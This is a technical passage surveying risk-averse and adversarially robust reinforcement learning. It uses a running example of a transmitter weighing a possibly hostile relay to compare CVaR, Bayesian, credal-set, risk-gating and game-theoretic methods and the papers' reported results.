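Suppose a transmitter must send 20 frames through the relay and cannot switch. If attacks occur independently with a 5% chance per frame, the return is 200 minus 50 for each attack, with a mean of 150. Now suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the relay is permanently hostile and attacks every frame, and a 95% chance that it never attacks. The mean return is still 150, but the return is now either 200, with probability 95%, or −800, with probability 5%.

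CVaR at 10% tells the two situations apart. With independent accidents, the worst tenth of episodes contain 2.9 attacks on average, which gives a CVaR of about 53. With a relay that may be bad for good, half of the worst tenth are episodes with 20 attacks and half are episodes with none, which gives −300. The gap widens with the length of the episode, as CVaR at 10% per frame shows:

| Frames in the episode | Independent attacks | Relay may be bad for good |
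|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −15 |
| 20 | 2.6 | −15 |
| 100 | 5.5 | −15 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | −15 |

Independent accidents, unlike a permanent fault, partly cancel out over many frames, so the per-frame figure climbs towards the mean of 7.5. By 1,000 frames it exceeds the 6 units of the transmitter's own link, and even this cautious agent would use the relay.

An operator cannot tell from an overall attack rate which column applies. If 5% of all frames are attacked, every relay may fail occasionally, or one relay in twenty may always fail. To tell which, the operator has to check the records for each relay. Spreading the traffic also helps if the faults are unrelated. A transmitter that sends one frame through each of 20 relays, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad, has a CVaR of 53 again. If one intruder controls either all of the relays or none, the CVaR is again −300.

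### What clean uses can teach

An agent that can watch the relay updates its belief as before. Let the belief that the relay is bad start at 5%, and suppose that a bad relay attacks one use in five while a sound one never attacks. The odds that the relay is bad are then 1 to 19. A clean use has probability 0.8 on a bad relay and 1 on a sound relay, so by Bayes' rule each clean use multiplies the odds by 0.8. After ten clean uses,

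$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{10 clean uses}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.05 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%$$

The chance of an attack in the next frame starts at 1% and falls as the agent's belief that the relay is hostile weakens. An agent that ranks single frames by CVaR at 10% accepts the relay once that chance is below 0.8%, which happens after only two uses without an attack.

One lost frame proves that the relay is bad only if sound relays never lose frames. If sound relays lose a frame by accident in 1% of uses, one lost frame raises the agent's belief that the relay is bad from 5% to only 51%.

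If every bad relay is patient and behaves well until it matters, clean uses provide no evidence and the belief stays at 5%. A designer can allow for both kinds of bad relay. If half are patient, ten clean uses lower the belief to 2.8%, and no number of them lowers it below 2.6%. That floor depends only on the prior, so clean uses cannot correct it if the prior is wrong.

### CVaR over all plausible environments

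*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return, accounting for uncertainty about both which environment the agent is in and what happens there by chance. It uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the agent's belief as well as the visible situation, so an action's value includes the value of what the agent will learn from it.

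An agent that accounts for what it will learn may choose a different route. Suppose the relay may be permanently bad, but the transmitter can switch links at any time during the 20 frames. Using its own link throughout returns 120. Starting on the relay and leaving after the first attack returns 200 if the relay is sound and −40 + 19 × 6 = 74 if it is bad. The CVaR of this plan at 10% is 137, so the cautious agent starts on the relay. An agent that ignored what it would learn would compare 120 with −300, the CVaR of staying on the relay, and never try the relay.

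To compute such plans, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes turned the problem into a two-player game against the imaginary opponent behind CVaR. At each step the opponent multiplies the probabilities of the possible next states by factors that average 1. The product of the factors along any path must not exceed $1/\alpha$, which acts as a budget for the whole episode. When $\alpha$ is 10%, the budget is ten. Against a relay that may be bad for good, the opponent uses the whole budget on the first frame and raises the chance of an attack from 5% to 50%. If the agent cannot leave, the other 19 attacks follow without any further change to the probabilities, and the expected number of attacks rises from 1 to 10. If the attacks are independent, the opponent has to raise the probability of each one separately, and the same budget raises the expected number only to 2.9.

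There are too many possible beliefs and budgets to list, so the algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures from the current belief, stores the average result of each branch, and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look best for the player whose turn it is. The opponent's factors can take any value within the budget, so the algorithm adds candidates gradually and uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials, to propose the next one. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested the algorithm on a betting game with unknown odds and a car-navigation problem, and reported that it clearly outperformed the baselines.

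The quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the prior. In the relay example, the agent starts on the relay if it puts the probability that the relay is bad at 6.3% or less. At 7%, the plan's CVaR is about 112, and the agent stays on its own link throughout. Few engineers could say whether 5% or 7% is the better estimate for someone else's equipment.

### Caution that shrinks as data arrive

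Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR at every step and only to the uncertainty about the model. If $\psi$ is the agent's current belief over models $\theta$, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\theta\sim\psi}\Big(r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[V(s')]\Big)$$

The expectation inside the brackets averages over chance within one model, and CVaR then averages the results over the worst share of the models. This makes the agent cautious about not knowing which model is correct, but not about chance within a known model. A relay known to fail by accident in 5% of frames therefore scores its plain mean, 7.5, because nothing about it is unknown. A relay that has a 5% chance of being permanently bad scores −15 at the 10% level.

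The formula also assumes that a new model is drawn at each step, and it keeps the belief fixed during an episode. The agent's estimate therefore leaves out the benefit of trying the relay and leaving after the first attack.

The learning algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw $n$ models at random from the current belief, where $n$ is $1/\alpha$ rounded up.
2. Find the policy with the highest value when CVaR is computed over these $n$ models alone.
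3. Follow that policy for a fixed number of steps.
4. Update the belief with what happened.

If the agent draws one model at random and acts as if it were true, it is using a standard method called Thompson sampling. Drawing more models makes the agent more careful. At the 10% level, it draws ten and gives each action its value under the worst of them.

This sampling makes the agent explore, but it also weakens the protection. If the agent believes there is a 5% chance that the relay is bad, ten draws will contain no bad relay with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In those episodes the relay scores 10 and the agent uses it, although the relay's exact CVaR is −15. That may be a reasonable compromise for a hazard that the agent can survive and learn from, but the 10% level protects the agent less in its first episodes than the formula suggests.

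Wang and Zhou prove that the cautious value is on average below the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations. For a single frame, the deduction is the standard deviation of the agent's estimate times 0.8 at the 50% level, 1.75 at the 10% level and 2.67 at the 1% level. Suppose attacks are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, which the agent does not know. After $N$ uses, the deduction at the 10% level is about $19/\sqrt{N}$. The relay's mean advantage over the agent's own link is 1.5 units, so the agent prefers the relay after roughly 163 uses at the 10% level and about 375 at the 1% level.

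The theorem assumes that the data keep covering all of the policy's actions in fixed proportions. An agent that has stopped using the relay collects no data about it, so its caution about the relay does not fade. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, but a patient opponent changes them.

Wang and Zhou tested the algorithm on Frozen Lake, a game where a player crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The player does not know how slippery the ice is or how hard it is to climb out of a hole. In the four versions of the game, each attempt to climb out succeeded with probability 10%, 20%, 60% or 80%. They measured regret, the value lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. At levels of 50%, 20% and 10%, the algorithm had less regret than Thompson sampling in every version. The best level was 1% in the version where holes were hardest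 to leave, 10% in the next hardest and 20% in the other two. High caution helped early, when the agent knew little, but could lead to more regret in the long run because the agent never found out that some holes were harmless.

Greater caution also took more computing time. A run took 253 seconds at the 1% level, 34 seconds at 10% and 10 seconds with Thompson sampling. Even in the version where the 1% level worked best, it was only slightly better than 10%.

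The regret guarantee for these sequential problems applies to a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. This algorithm adds a bonus to the value of actions that the agent has rarely tried, so a transmitter would be rewarded for trying the relay it knows least about. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Wang and Zhou could not prove this without the bonus, although their introduction criticises an earlier robust method for using such a bonus, which they say compromises the robustness of the value function.

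### A risk measure on the models

Learning during operation does not help if the danger first appears after training ends. A transmitter may train with a reliable relay and later be connected to a different one. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) address this gap between the training environment and the one the agent will meet. They call the gap irreducible, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, because more training data will not close it.

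The designer chooses a distribution $\mu$ over possible models and a coherent risk measure $\rho$, and the agent applies the measure across the models at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{P\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

The same rule, with the sign reversed, gives a pessimistic estimate of the cost in a constrained problem. The agent then maximises the pessimistic reward while keeping the pessimistic cost under the limit.

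Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to guarding against an ambiguity set. Every coherent measure implies an opponent, which here reweights $\mu$ separately for each state and action, within limits that $\rho$ sets. The equivalence saves a lot of computation because the agent only has to sort a few sampled values and take a weighted average, whereas robust methods usually search for the worst model throughout training.

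Their implementation needs data from only one environment. For each recorded move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the algorithm makes five altered copies in which every coordinate of the move is up to 20% larger or smaller. It computes the value of each copy, sorts the copies from worst to best, and weights them 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. These weights come from the Wang transform, a risk measure that shifts probability smoothly towards bad outcomes.

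The tests used five simulated robot tasks with a limit on total cost. Each policy was trained in one environment and then tested in a range of altered ones. The table shows how often the policies stayed within the limit, along with their reward and cost relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
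| Altered copies, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered copies, risk-averse weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Varied simulators, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Varied simulators, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| An adversary takes over 5% of actions in training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Averaging over altered models produced most of the gain in safety, raising the share within the limit by 23 percentage points. The risk-averse weights added another 6. Training with an adversary was about as safe, but it requires letting something interfere with the robot, which may be dangerous outside a simulator.

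In the two rows for varied simulators, the result depended on which parameter was varied. Varying the one that later changed in the test raised the share within the limit from 51% to 76%, while varying another raised it only to 55%. The altered copies did well without requiring anyone to know which parameter would change, because the test environments were moderately different versions of the same robot. Copies made this way don't represent a hostile relay, which is a different kind of change. If the state records how much traffic arrived, altering a clean frame by up to 20% turns 10 units into 8 to 12. None of these copies contains an attack, and all of them are better than the agent's own link.

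The user therefore has to include the possibility of an attack in the model distribution $\mu$. If $\mu$ assigns a 5% probability to a relay that always attacks, the Wang transform used in the experiments raises that probability to about 19%. This lowers the relay's value in a frame to 0.7, so the agent chooses its own link. Queeney and Benosman state the limitation more generally, noting that the protection depends on the model distribution and risk measure the user selects.

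### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. The agent does not rank them by likelihood, so it needs no prior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines such sets with CVaR to guard against errors in the distribution itself.

They decide what is plausible by relative likelihood. Suppose an agent has used a component $k$ times and recorded $c$ failures. The failure rate that explains this record best is $c/k$. The credal set contains every rate that explains it at least a chosen fraction as well, 15% in their driving experiment. With no failures on record, the best estimate is zero, but the set contains every rate up to

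$$1 - 0.15^{1/k}$$

This upper limit is 85% after one clean use, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

The agent then looks for the policy with the best CVaR under the least favourable distribution in the set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\max_\pi \max_z \Big(z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q\big[(z-G)_+\big]\Big)$$

The agent fixes the threshold $z$ before the worst distribution is chosen, so the result is never higher than the true worst-case CVaR, and any error is on the side of caution.

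In the relay example, a credal agent that ranks single frames by CVaR at 10% accepts the relay after 237 clean uses, when its set no longer contains rates above 0.8%. An agent that applied the same CVaR to the observed frequency would accept the relay after one clean use, and the Bayesian agent described earlier needed two. If the credal agent used only the worst-case mean, it could accept rates up to 8% and would need 23 clean uses.

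In the driving experiment, a car moves on a small grid where the short route to the target crosses three hazard cells. Each has a 10% chance of causing a crash, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. The short route takes 8 steps and has an expected reward of 20.4, while a 26-step detour always earns 14. The car plans entirely from records containing 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but only $k$ observations of each hazard cell, with $k$ between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues generated 150 sets of records for each $k$ and ran 1,000 drives with each resulting plan.

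Of the three agents compared, the one that maximised average reward took the hazardous road for nearly every $k$ and crashed in about 27% of drives. The agent that applied CVaR at 10% to the observed crash rates was unsafe when $k$ was small, because it treated a cell with no recorded crash as perfectly safe. The agent with credal sets did not crash at any $k$.

On a larger map, the short route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% crash risk, for a total risk of about 13%. The agent that applied CVaR to observed rates still took this route with 67 observations per hazard cell. With 90 observations, it took the route in 73% of the data sets, and it always chose the detour only with 167 or more. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation on.

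These experiments clearly show how CVaR fails when it is computed from a point estimate. They are a weaker test of the credal agent, because it would have taken the detour whatever the records contained. Even after 50 observations without a crash, its set still includes crash rates of up to 3.7% per hazard cell, or nearly 11% for the three cells together. At that rate, the worst tenth of drives could all end in a crash, so the short route scores about −11, compared with about −2 for the detour. On the small map, the agent would switch only after roughly 80 clean observations of each hazard cell, more than it ever received. It never had enough observations to switch on the larger map either. Since the hazards were real on both maps, the experiments do not measure what the credal agent loses by avoiding a rarely observed route that is in fact safe.

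The detour also won because the agent had observed it often. After 1,000 observations per cell, a crash rate of 0.19% is still plausible in each ordinary cell, which adds up to 4.6% over the detour. With only 100 observations per cell, the total would be 38%. If the agent knew every cell equally badly, the shorter route would have the better worst case simply because it has fewer cells. A credal agent therefore needs a fallback with a good record, such as the transmitter's own link.

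In a simulated hospital task, the credal method helped more when data on a rare group of patients were scarcer. A program had to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care, and sending home a patient with sepsis had a cost of 20. The rare group had sepsis with unusual symptoms, and the training data included only 6 of them. The credal program estimated sets of plausible probabilities from similar patients on record, with wider sets where it found few. Its CVaR at 10% was 6.7, compared with 10.2 for a program that minimised the average cost, but its average cost was higher, at 1.97 compared with 1.63. With 30 patients from the rare group, the average-minimising program's CVaR improved to 7.4, while the credal program's was about 6.5.

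With a credal set, the designer does not have to say how probable a bad relay is, but still has to decide how implausible a failure rate must be before the agent may ignore it. Lowering that threshold from 15% to 5% would raise the number of clean uses the transmitter needs from 237 to 373. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and occur at a fixed rate. If a relay waits before attacking, each clean use still shrinks the set and misleads the agent, just as it would mislead a Bayesian agent whose prior does not include such relays.

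### Estimating only the near-term risk

These methods all have to compare whole environments, and planning over beliefs is often too slow for a controller that must act every few milliseconds. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the belief with a narrower estimate of how likely each available action is to cause a safety violation soon.

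Their controller summarises the last few observations and actions, and a learned predictor turns this summary $o$ and a candidate action $a$ into a risk $\hat\rho(o,a)$ between 0 and 1. Several critics, five by default in the glucose tests, separately estimate the action's long-run value. The controller combines the highest estimate $Q^+$ and the lowest estimate $Q^-$ into

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(o,a) = (1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+(o,a) + \hat\rho\,Q^-(o,a)$$

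The agent discards actions whose predicted risk is above a limit and picks the remaining action with the highest combined value. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. During training, the reward also includes a penalty for predicted risk.

The rule has a weakness when the agent knows little. Suppose the critics' estimates for the relay range from 10 down to −15, and the predicted risk is 5%. The combined value is 8.75, so the controller uses the relay. A wide range of estimates is usually a sign of missing data, but the formula gives a value close to the highest estimate whenever the predicted risk is low. The predicted risk may be low only because the records contain no attack. A credal agent treats the same lack of data as a reason to avoid the relay.

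Liu and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They compared it with nine standard methods and a planner that tracks a belief. The table shows the results for five of the methods.

| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Circle task: reward | Circle task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 11.4 | 110 | 25.2 | 278 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 8.1 | 90 | 23.1 | 265 |
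| PCPO, which projects updates towards the limit | −0.7 | 6 | 3.1 | 52 |
| Belief planning | −0.7 | 102 | 9.5 | 237 |
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 37 | 10.9 | 106 |

Risk gating had the highest reward per unit of cost in both tasks, but not the lowest cost in either. Compared with unrestricted PPO, it cut cost by about two thirds and reward by slightly more than half. In the Circle task its ratio was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for PPO, a small lead given how much the rewards varied between runs. The ratio is also of little use to a designer with a fixed cost limit. The paper normalises costs by dividing them by 25, and risk gating's cost was about 1.5 times that level in the Goal task and 4.3 times in the Circle task. Only PCPO's cost fell below 25, and only in the Goal task, where its reward was negative.

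The reduction in computation was clearer. In a simulator of blood glucose control, where the controller cannot see meals or the delayed effect of insulin, each decision took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 62 milliseconds under belief planning. Adult patients spent 82% of the time in the target range, compared with 74% under belief planning. They spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, less than the 11.6% under belief planning but about twice as much as under ordinary PPO.

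Liu and colleagues give an informal bound on the loss in value compared with an ideal controller that sees the full history. The bound multiplies the information that the short summary loses by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. It is therefore useful only if the recent past contains almost everything that matters. In the glucose tests, eight steps, or 24 minutes, were enough for good results. A relay can easily break this condition. If the summary covers eight frames, an attack drops out of it after eight frames without another attack, and the controller may go back to a relay that a full belief update would have ruled out permanently.

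## When a hostile part acts against the agent

The priors and credal sets of the previous section describe a component that does not react to the agent. An opponent may react, so the model becomes a stochastic game. In each state $s$ the agent's action $a$ and the opponent's action $\bar a$ together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The usual assumption is a zero-sum game, in which the opponent wants the agent's return to be as low as possible. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return, the *maximin* policy:

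$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\bar\pi}[G]$$

If the opponent sees each action before it responds, the agent can work backwards from the end of the episode with a minimum inside the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{\bar a} \Big( R(s,a,\bar a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big)$$

### Planning against an all-powerful opponent

Against an opponent that can attack in every frame, the agent always uses its own link. This gives up the relay's average advantage of 1.5 units per frame, which may be acceptable. The result is worse if the opponent can also disrupt the agent's own link and cause the same loss of 40 there. The maximin policy is then to send nothing, which yields 0, even if the opponent rarely acts.

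*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this on a small grid with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary planner went to the goal, but a robust planner, which allowed for large changes to the result of every move, avoided the path to it. Learning against an opponent that can make such changes also fails because an agent that never earns a reward has no signal for which actions are better.

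The paper's remedy is to weaken the opponent so that the agent can still get at least the worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. For the relay, the worst-case return is −40 and the normal return is 10. With a share of 30%, the agent must be able to get at least −25, so the opponent may attack in at most 70% of frames. The agent still prefers its own link at this share. It would switch to the relay only at a share above 92%, where the opponent may attack in fewer than 8% of frames.

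This remedy works only if the worst case is worse for some actions than for others. If the opponent can push both links down to −40, a share of 30% leaves the relay at −25 and the agent's own link at −26.2, so the agent still uses the relay, as it would without an opponent. In experiments with neural networks, intermediate shares produced policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and still did well without attacks. These policies outperformed those trained against attacks of a fixed or randomly chosen strength.

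### Opponents with partial control

Other methods limit the opponent from the start. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which alternates between training the agent to raise the reward and training an opponent to lower it. The designer decides what the opponent may do, such as pushing a simulated robot, adding noise to the agent's actions or occasionally taking control.

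In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the opponent adds a disturbance of limited size to each action. This suits a steering angle or a transmission power, but not a relay, which can destroy a frame without changing the agent's action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) limits how often the opponent acts. The opponent takes control with a fixed probability, written $\kappa$ here, and picks the worst possible action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) treats this probability as an upper limit and lets the agent learn from its own episodes.

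Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, built this opponent into Q-learning. Their version replaces the value of the best next action with a weighted average of the best and the worst:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\Big((1-\kappa)\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) + \kappa\min_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent then adds $\eta\,\delta_t$ to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

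To apply this to the relay example, treat the moment when the relay holds a frame as a separate state with two possible moves, forwarding the frame for 10 units or destroying it for −40. Suppose $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, there is no discounting, and the agent's estimate for handing a frame to the relay is 10. Handing it over brings no immediate reward, so

$$\delta = 0 + \big(0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-40)\big) - 10 = -2.5$$

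and the estimate falls to 9.75. Further steps bring it down to 7.5, although no attack has taken place. Ordinary Q-learning would leave it at 10.

The agent does need to know the penalty for the harmful move. In the grid worlds of Klima and colleagues, the opponent chooses among the agent's own moves, so the agent can learn the penalty for stepping off the cliff by sometimes doing so while exploring. A transmitter cannot make someone else's relay destroy a frame, so it cannot learn that penalty by exploring, and an engineer has to supply the value of −40.

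For two cooperating agents, the result also depends on who moves last. *Learning robust policies when losing control*, an earlier workshop paper by Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, keeps one agent's planned action fixed while the opponent picks the worst action for the other. The 2019 formula takes a minimum over the compromised agent's actions and, inside it, a maximum over the healthy agent's actions. If the formula is read in the usual order, the healthy agent can respond to the attack in the same step. A transmitter would switch to its own link in time, so an attack would yield 6 instead of −40, and the relay would be worth 9.8 at $\kappa = 5\%$. But the 2019 paper states that the attacker moves last, which matches the earlier formula and gives 7.5.

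The 2019 paper proves that for any fixed $\kappa$ the estimates converge to the best values against this opponent. In one of its experiments, two agents jointly steer a robot around puddles on a grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for each puddle. Q-learning found a path of 6 steps. At $\kappa = 1\%$ the path was the same length but further from the puddles, and at 10% it was 8 steps long.

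The designer has to choose $\kappa$, so Klima and colleagues also tested values that didn't match the actual attack rate. They trained with $\kappa = 10\%$ and tested with attack rates from 2.5% to 20%, and their methods still beat the standard ones in most cases. In the workshop paper, an agent trained with $\kappa = 1\%$ did best up to an attack rate of 5%.

In these tests, however, the opponent chooses its action but acts at random times. Suppose one frame in a hundred is urgent and has ten times the usual stakes, so that the relay yields 100, or −400 if attacked, and the agent's own link yields 60. If attacks hit a random 5% of frames, the relay yields 75 on average in urgent frames, so the agent uses it. An opponent that saves its attacks for urgent frames can make the relay the worse choice there without raising its overall attack rate above 5%.

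### A cautious driver against a risk-seeking opponent

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, combined RARL with a measure of risk. In a racing simulator, a driver and an opponent took turns controlling the same car, with ten steps for the driver and then one for the opponent. Each player had an ensemble of ten value estimates trained on different samples of the data. The variance across the ensemble served as the measure of risk, and the players chose actions by

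$$\hat Q_{\text{driver}} = Q - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[Q], \qquad \hat Q_{\text{opponent}} = Q + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[Q]$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Each player's $Q$ refers to its own reward, and the opponent's reward is the negative of the driver's. The driver therefore avoided actions on which its estimates disagreed, while the opponent sought them out.

The penalty for damaging the car or getting it stuck was 2.5 units, far more than a step of good driving could earn. The opponent joined only after 550,000 steps, because a driver that faced it from the start earned nothing. The table shows the average penalty per episode for these catastrophes.

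| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random interference, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, opponent, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against a trained opponent, the full method incurred about 0.04 catastrophe penalties per episode, compared with 1.6 for the single network. Training against an opponent and adding the risk terms both helped, but neither alone came close to this result. The paper describes its figures as averages of the best rewards, so typical performance may have been worse.

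The risk terms affected training only. During tests, the driver chose the action with the highest average estimate. The improvement must therefore come from the situations that the two players created and learned from during training.

Disagreement within an ensemble is also an unreliable sign of danger. Suppose nine of ten estimates of the relay's value are 10 and one is −15. The mean is 7.5 and the variance 56, so the adjusted value is 1.9 and the agent uses its own link. After many more frames, all ten estimates settle at 7.5, the variance disappears, and the agent uses the relay even though attacks are as frequent as before. If the relay has never attacked, all ten estimates equal 10 and the measure shows no risk.

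Testing against the opponent from training can also overstate robustness, because the agent has had time to adapt to it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a successor, uses a stricter test that freezes the trained agent and then trains an opponent specifically to exploit it. The paper reports that its method, RACER, scored best in this test on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each.

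### Hidden team members who replace their actions

In Sun and Wang's centrally controlled team, the learner has no practice opponent and no estimate of how often the real one acts. The opponent here is an insider with a fixed set of members, unknown to the learner. Let $W(\pi)$ be the return that a policy guarantees against the worst replacements, and let $v^*$ be the highest such guarantee. In these symbols, the security regret over $K$ episodes is

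$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\text{sec}}_K = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. If $m_k$ is the expected return under the opponent's actual behaviour in that episode, the regret splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\text{sec}}_K = \underbrace{\sum_k (v^* - m_k)}_{\text{return regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{response gap } D_K}$$

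In the relay example with one frame per episode, $v^*$ is 6, and using a compromised relay guarantees only −40. If the relay forwards the frame anyway, the agent receives 10, so the return regret is −4 and the response gap is 50, for a security regret of 46. If the relay attacks, the return regret is 46 and the gap is zero, so the security regret is again 46. The agent sees a sign of a problem only when the relay attacks. The lower bound described earlier shows that, because the gap can be hidden in this way, no algorithm can guarantee low security regret against every opponent.

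Even apart from this gap, learning is hard because the agent has no trustworthy reference data. Most robust learning methods start from samples of a normal environment and guard against models close to it. Here every sample depends on both how the environment works and what the opponent did, and the learner cannot separate the two.

Sun and Wang's algorithm doesn't try to identify the compromised members or reconstruct their actions. It works with candidate guarantees. A candidate recommends an action for each state and time step, and sets a minimum for the reward plus the value of what follows, such as "the own link yields at least 6 whatever the opponent does". In each episode the algorithm takes four steps:

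1. Predict the rewards and states that each possible policy would produce.
2. Keep the candidates that have stayed close enough to earlier predictions.
3. Choose probabilities for the policies so that no remaining candidate promises much more than the predicted return. Candidates that clearly conflict with the current predictions don't count here, because the coming episode will test them.
4. Draw a policy with these probabilities, run it, and use the result to improve the predictions.

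The last step works like a betting market. Simulated bettors gain or lose wealth depending on how the predictions compare with the outcomes, and this changes the next predictions. An earlier algorithm by Appel and Kosoy treated the values that follow each state separately. Sun and Wang use one shared set of later values for all states at the same time step, so their algorithm has less to estimate.

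With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Reg}^{\text{sec}}_K\big] \le \tilde O\big(H^2 S\sqrt{AK}\big) + \mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term bounds the return regret however the opponent plays, and it grows more slowly than $K$. In the relay example, the agent's average yield per frame would therefore eventually be at least about 6, even against a relay that builds up trust before attacking. The agent may still rely on such a relay while it behaves well. The bound limits the total damage, provided that the loss in any one frame is limited.

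The guarantee is useful only once its bound falls below the largest possible regret. With one frame per episode, one state and four joint actions (two routes for the agent and two moves for the relay), this takes about 5.1 million episodes under the published constants. The proof also assumes a subroutine that solves the third step almost exactly, and Sun and Wang do not show that an efficient one exists.

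The paper compares its bound, which grows with $\sqrt K$, with an earlier bound for hidden opponents that grows with $K^{2/3}$. The earlier bound depends less on the number of states, so the new one is lower only when the number of episodes $K$ exceeds $S^4/A$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states and four joint actions, that threshold is 25 million episodes.

### Reward within limits against an opponent

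An opponent can also try to make the agent break a safety limit. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that stay within the limit against every opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_r(\pi,\bar\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\bar\pi} J_u(\pi,\bar\pi) \ge b$$

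Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_u$ is the expected total of a safety score, and $b$ is the minimum for that score.

The Lagrangian method for CMDPs, which penalises breaking the limit, can fail because the opponent that most reduces the reward may differ from the one that most reduces safety. Suppose a compromised relay can either delay traffic, for a reward of 4 and a safety score of 1, or copy it, for a reward of 10 and a safety score of 0.9. If the safety score must be at least 0.8, the policy is safe in both cases and its worst-case reward is 4. With a penalty weight of 100, an opponent that minimises the combined score $J_r + 100(J_u - 0.8)$ gets 24 by delaying and 20 by copying, so it copies and the calculation misses the worst-case reward of 4.

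Ganguly and colleagues instead use a penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the limit:

$$J_r - \lambda\,[\,b - J_u\,]_+$$

In the example, neither attack incurs a penalty, so the opponent delays the traffic and the policy correctly scores 4. If copying lowered the safety score to 0.7, the penalty would be 10 and the policy would score 0. With a large enough $\lambda$, an unsafe policy scores lower than any safe one.

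Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of how the next state depends on the present state and both players' actions. An ensemble of neural networks supplies a prediction and a margin of error. Within that margin, the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of each policy pair's reward and safety, marked $o$ below, and a pessimistic one, marked $p$. It then chooses a policy for each player:

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi}\Big(J_r^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi) - \lambda\big[b - J_u^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big)$$

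$$\bar\pi_t \in \arg\min_{\bar\pi}\Big(J_r^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi) - \lambda\big[b - J_u^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big)$$

Each player thus assumes that uncertain outcomes will favor it, so the agent tries routes that might work well and the opponent tries attacks that might do great damage. In the relay example, the agent would use the relay early on, the opponent would attack it, and the loss of 40 would soon appear in the data. An opponent that only repeated attacks it had already measured might never discover the worst one.

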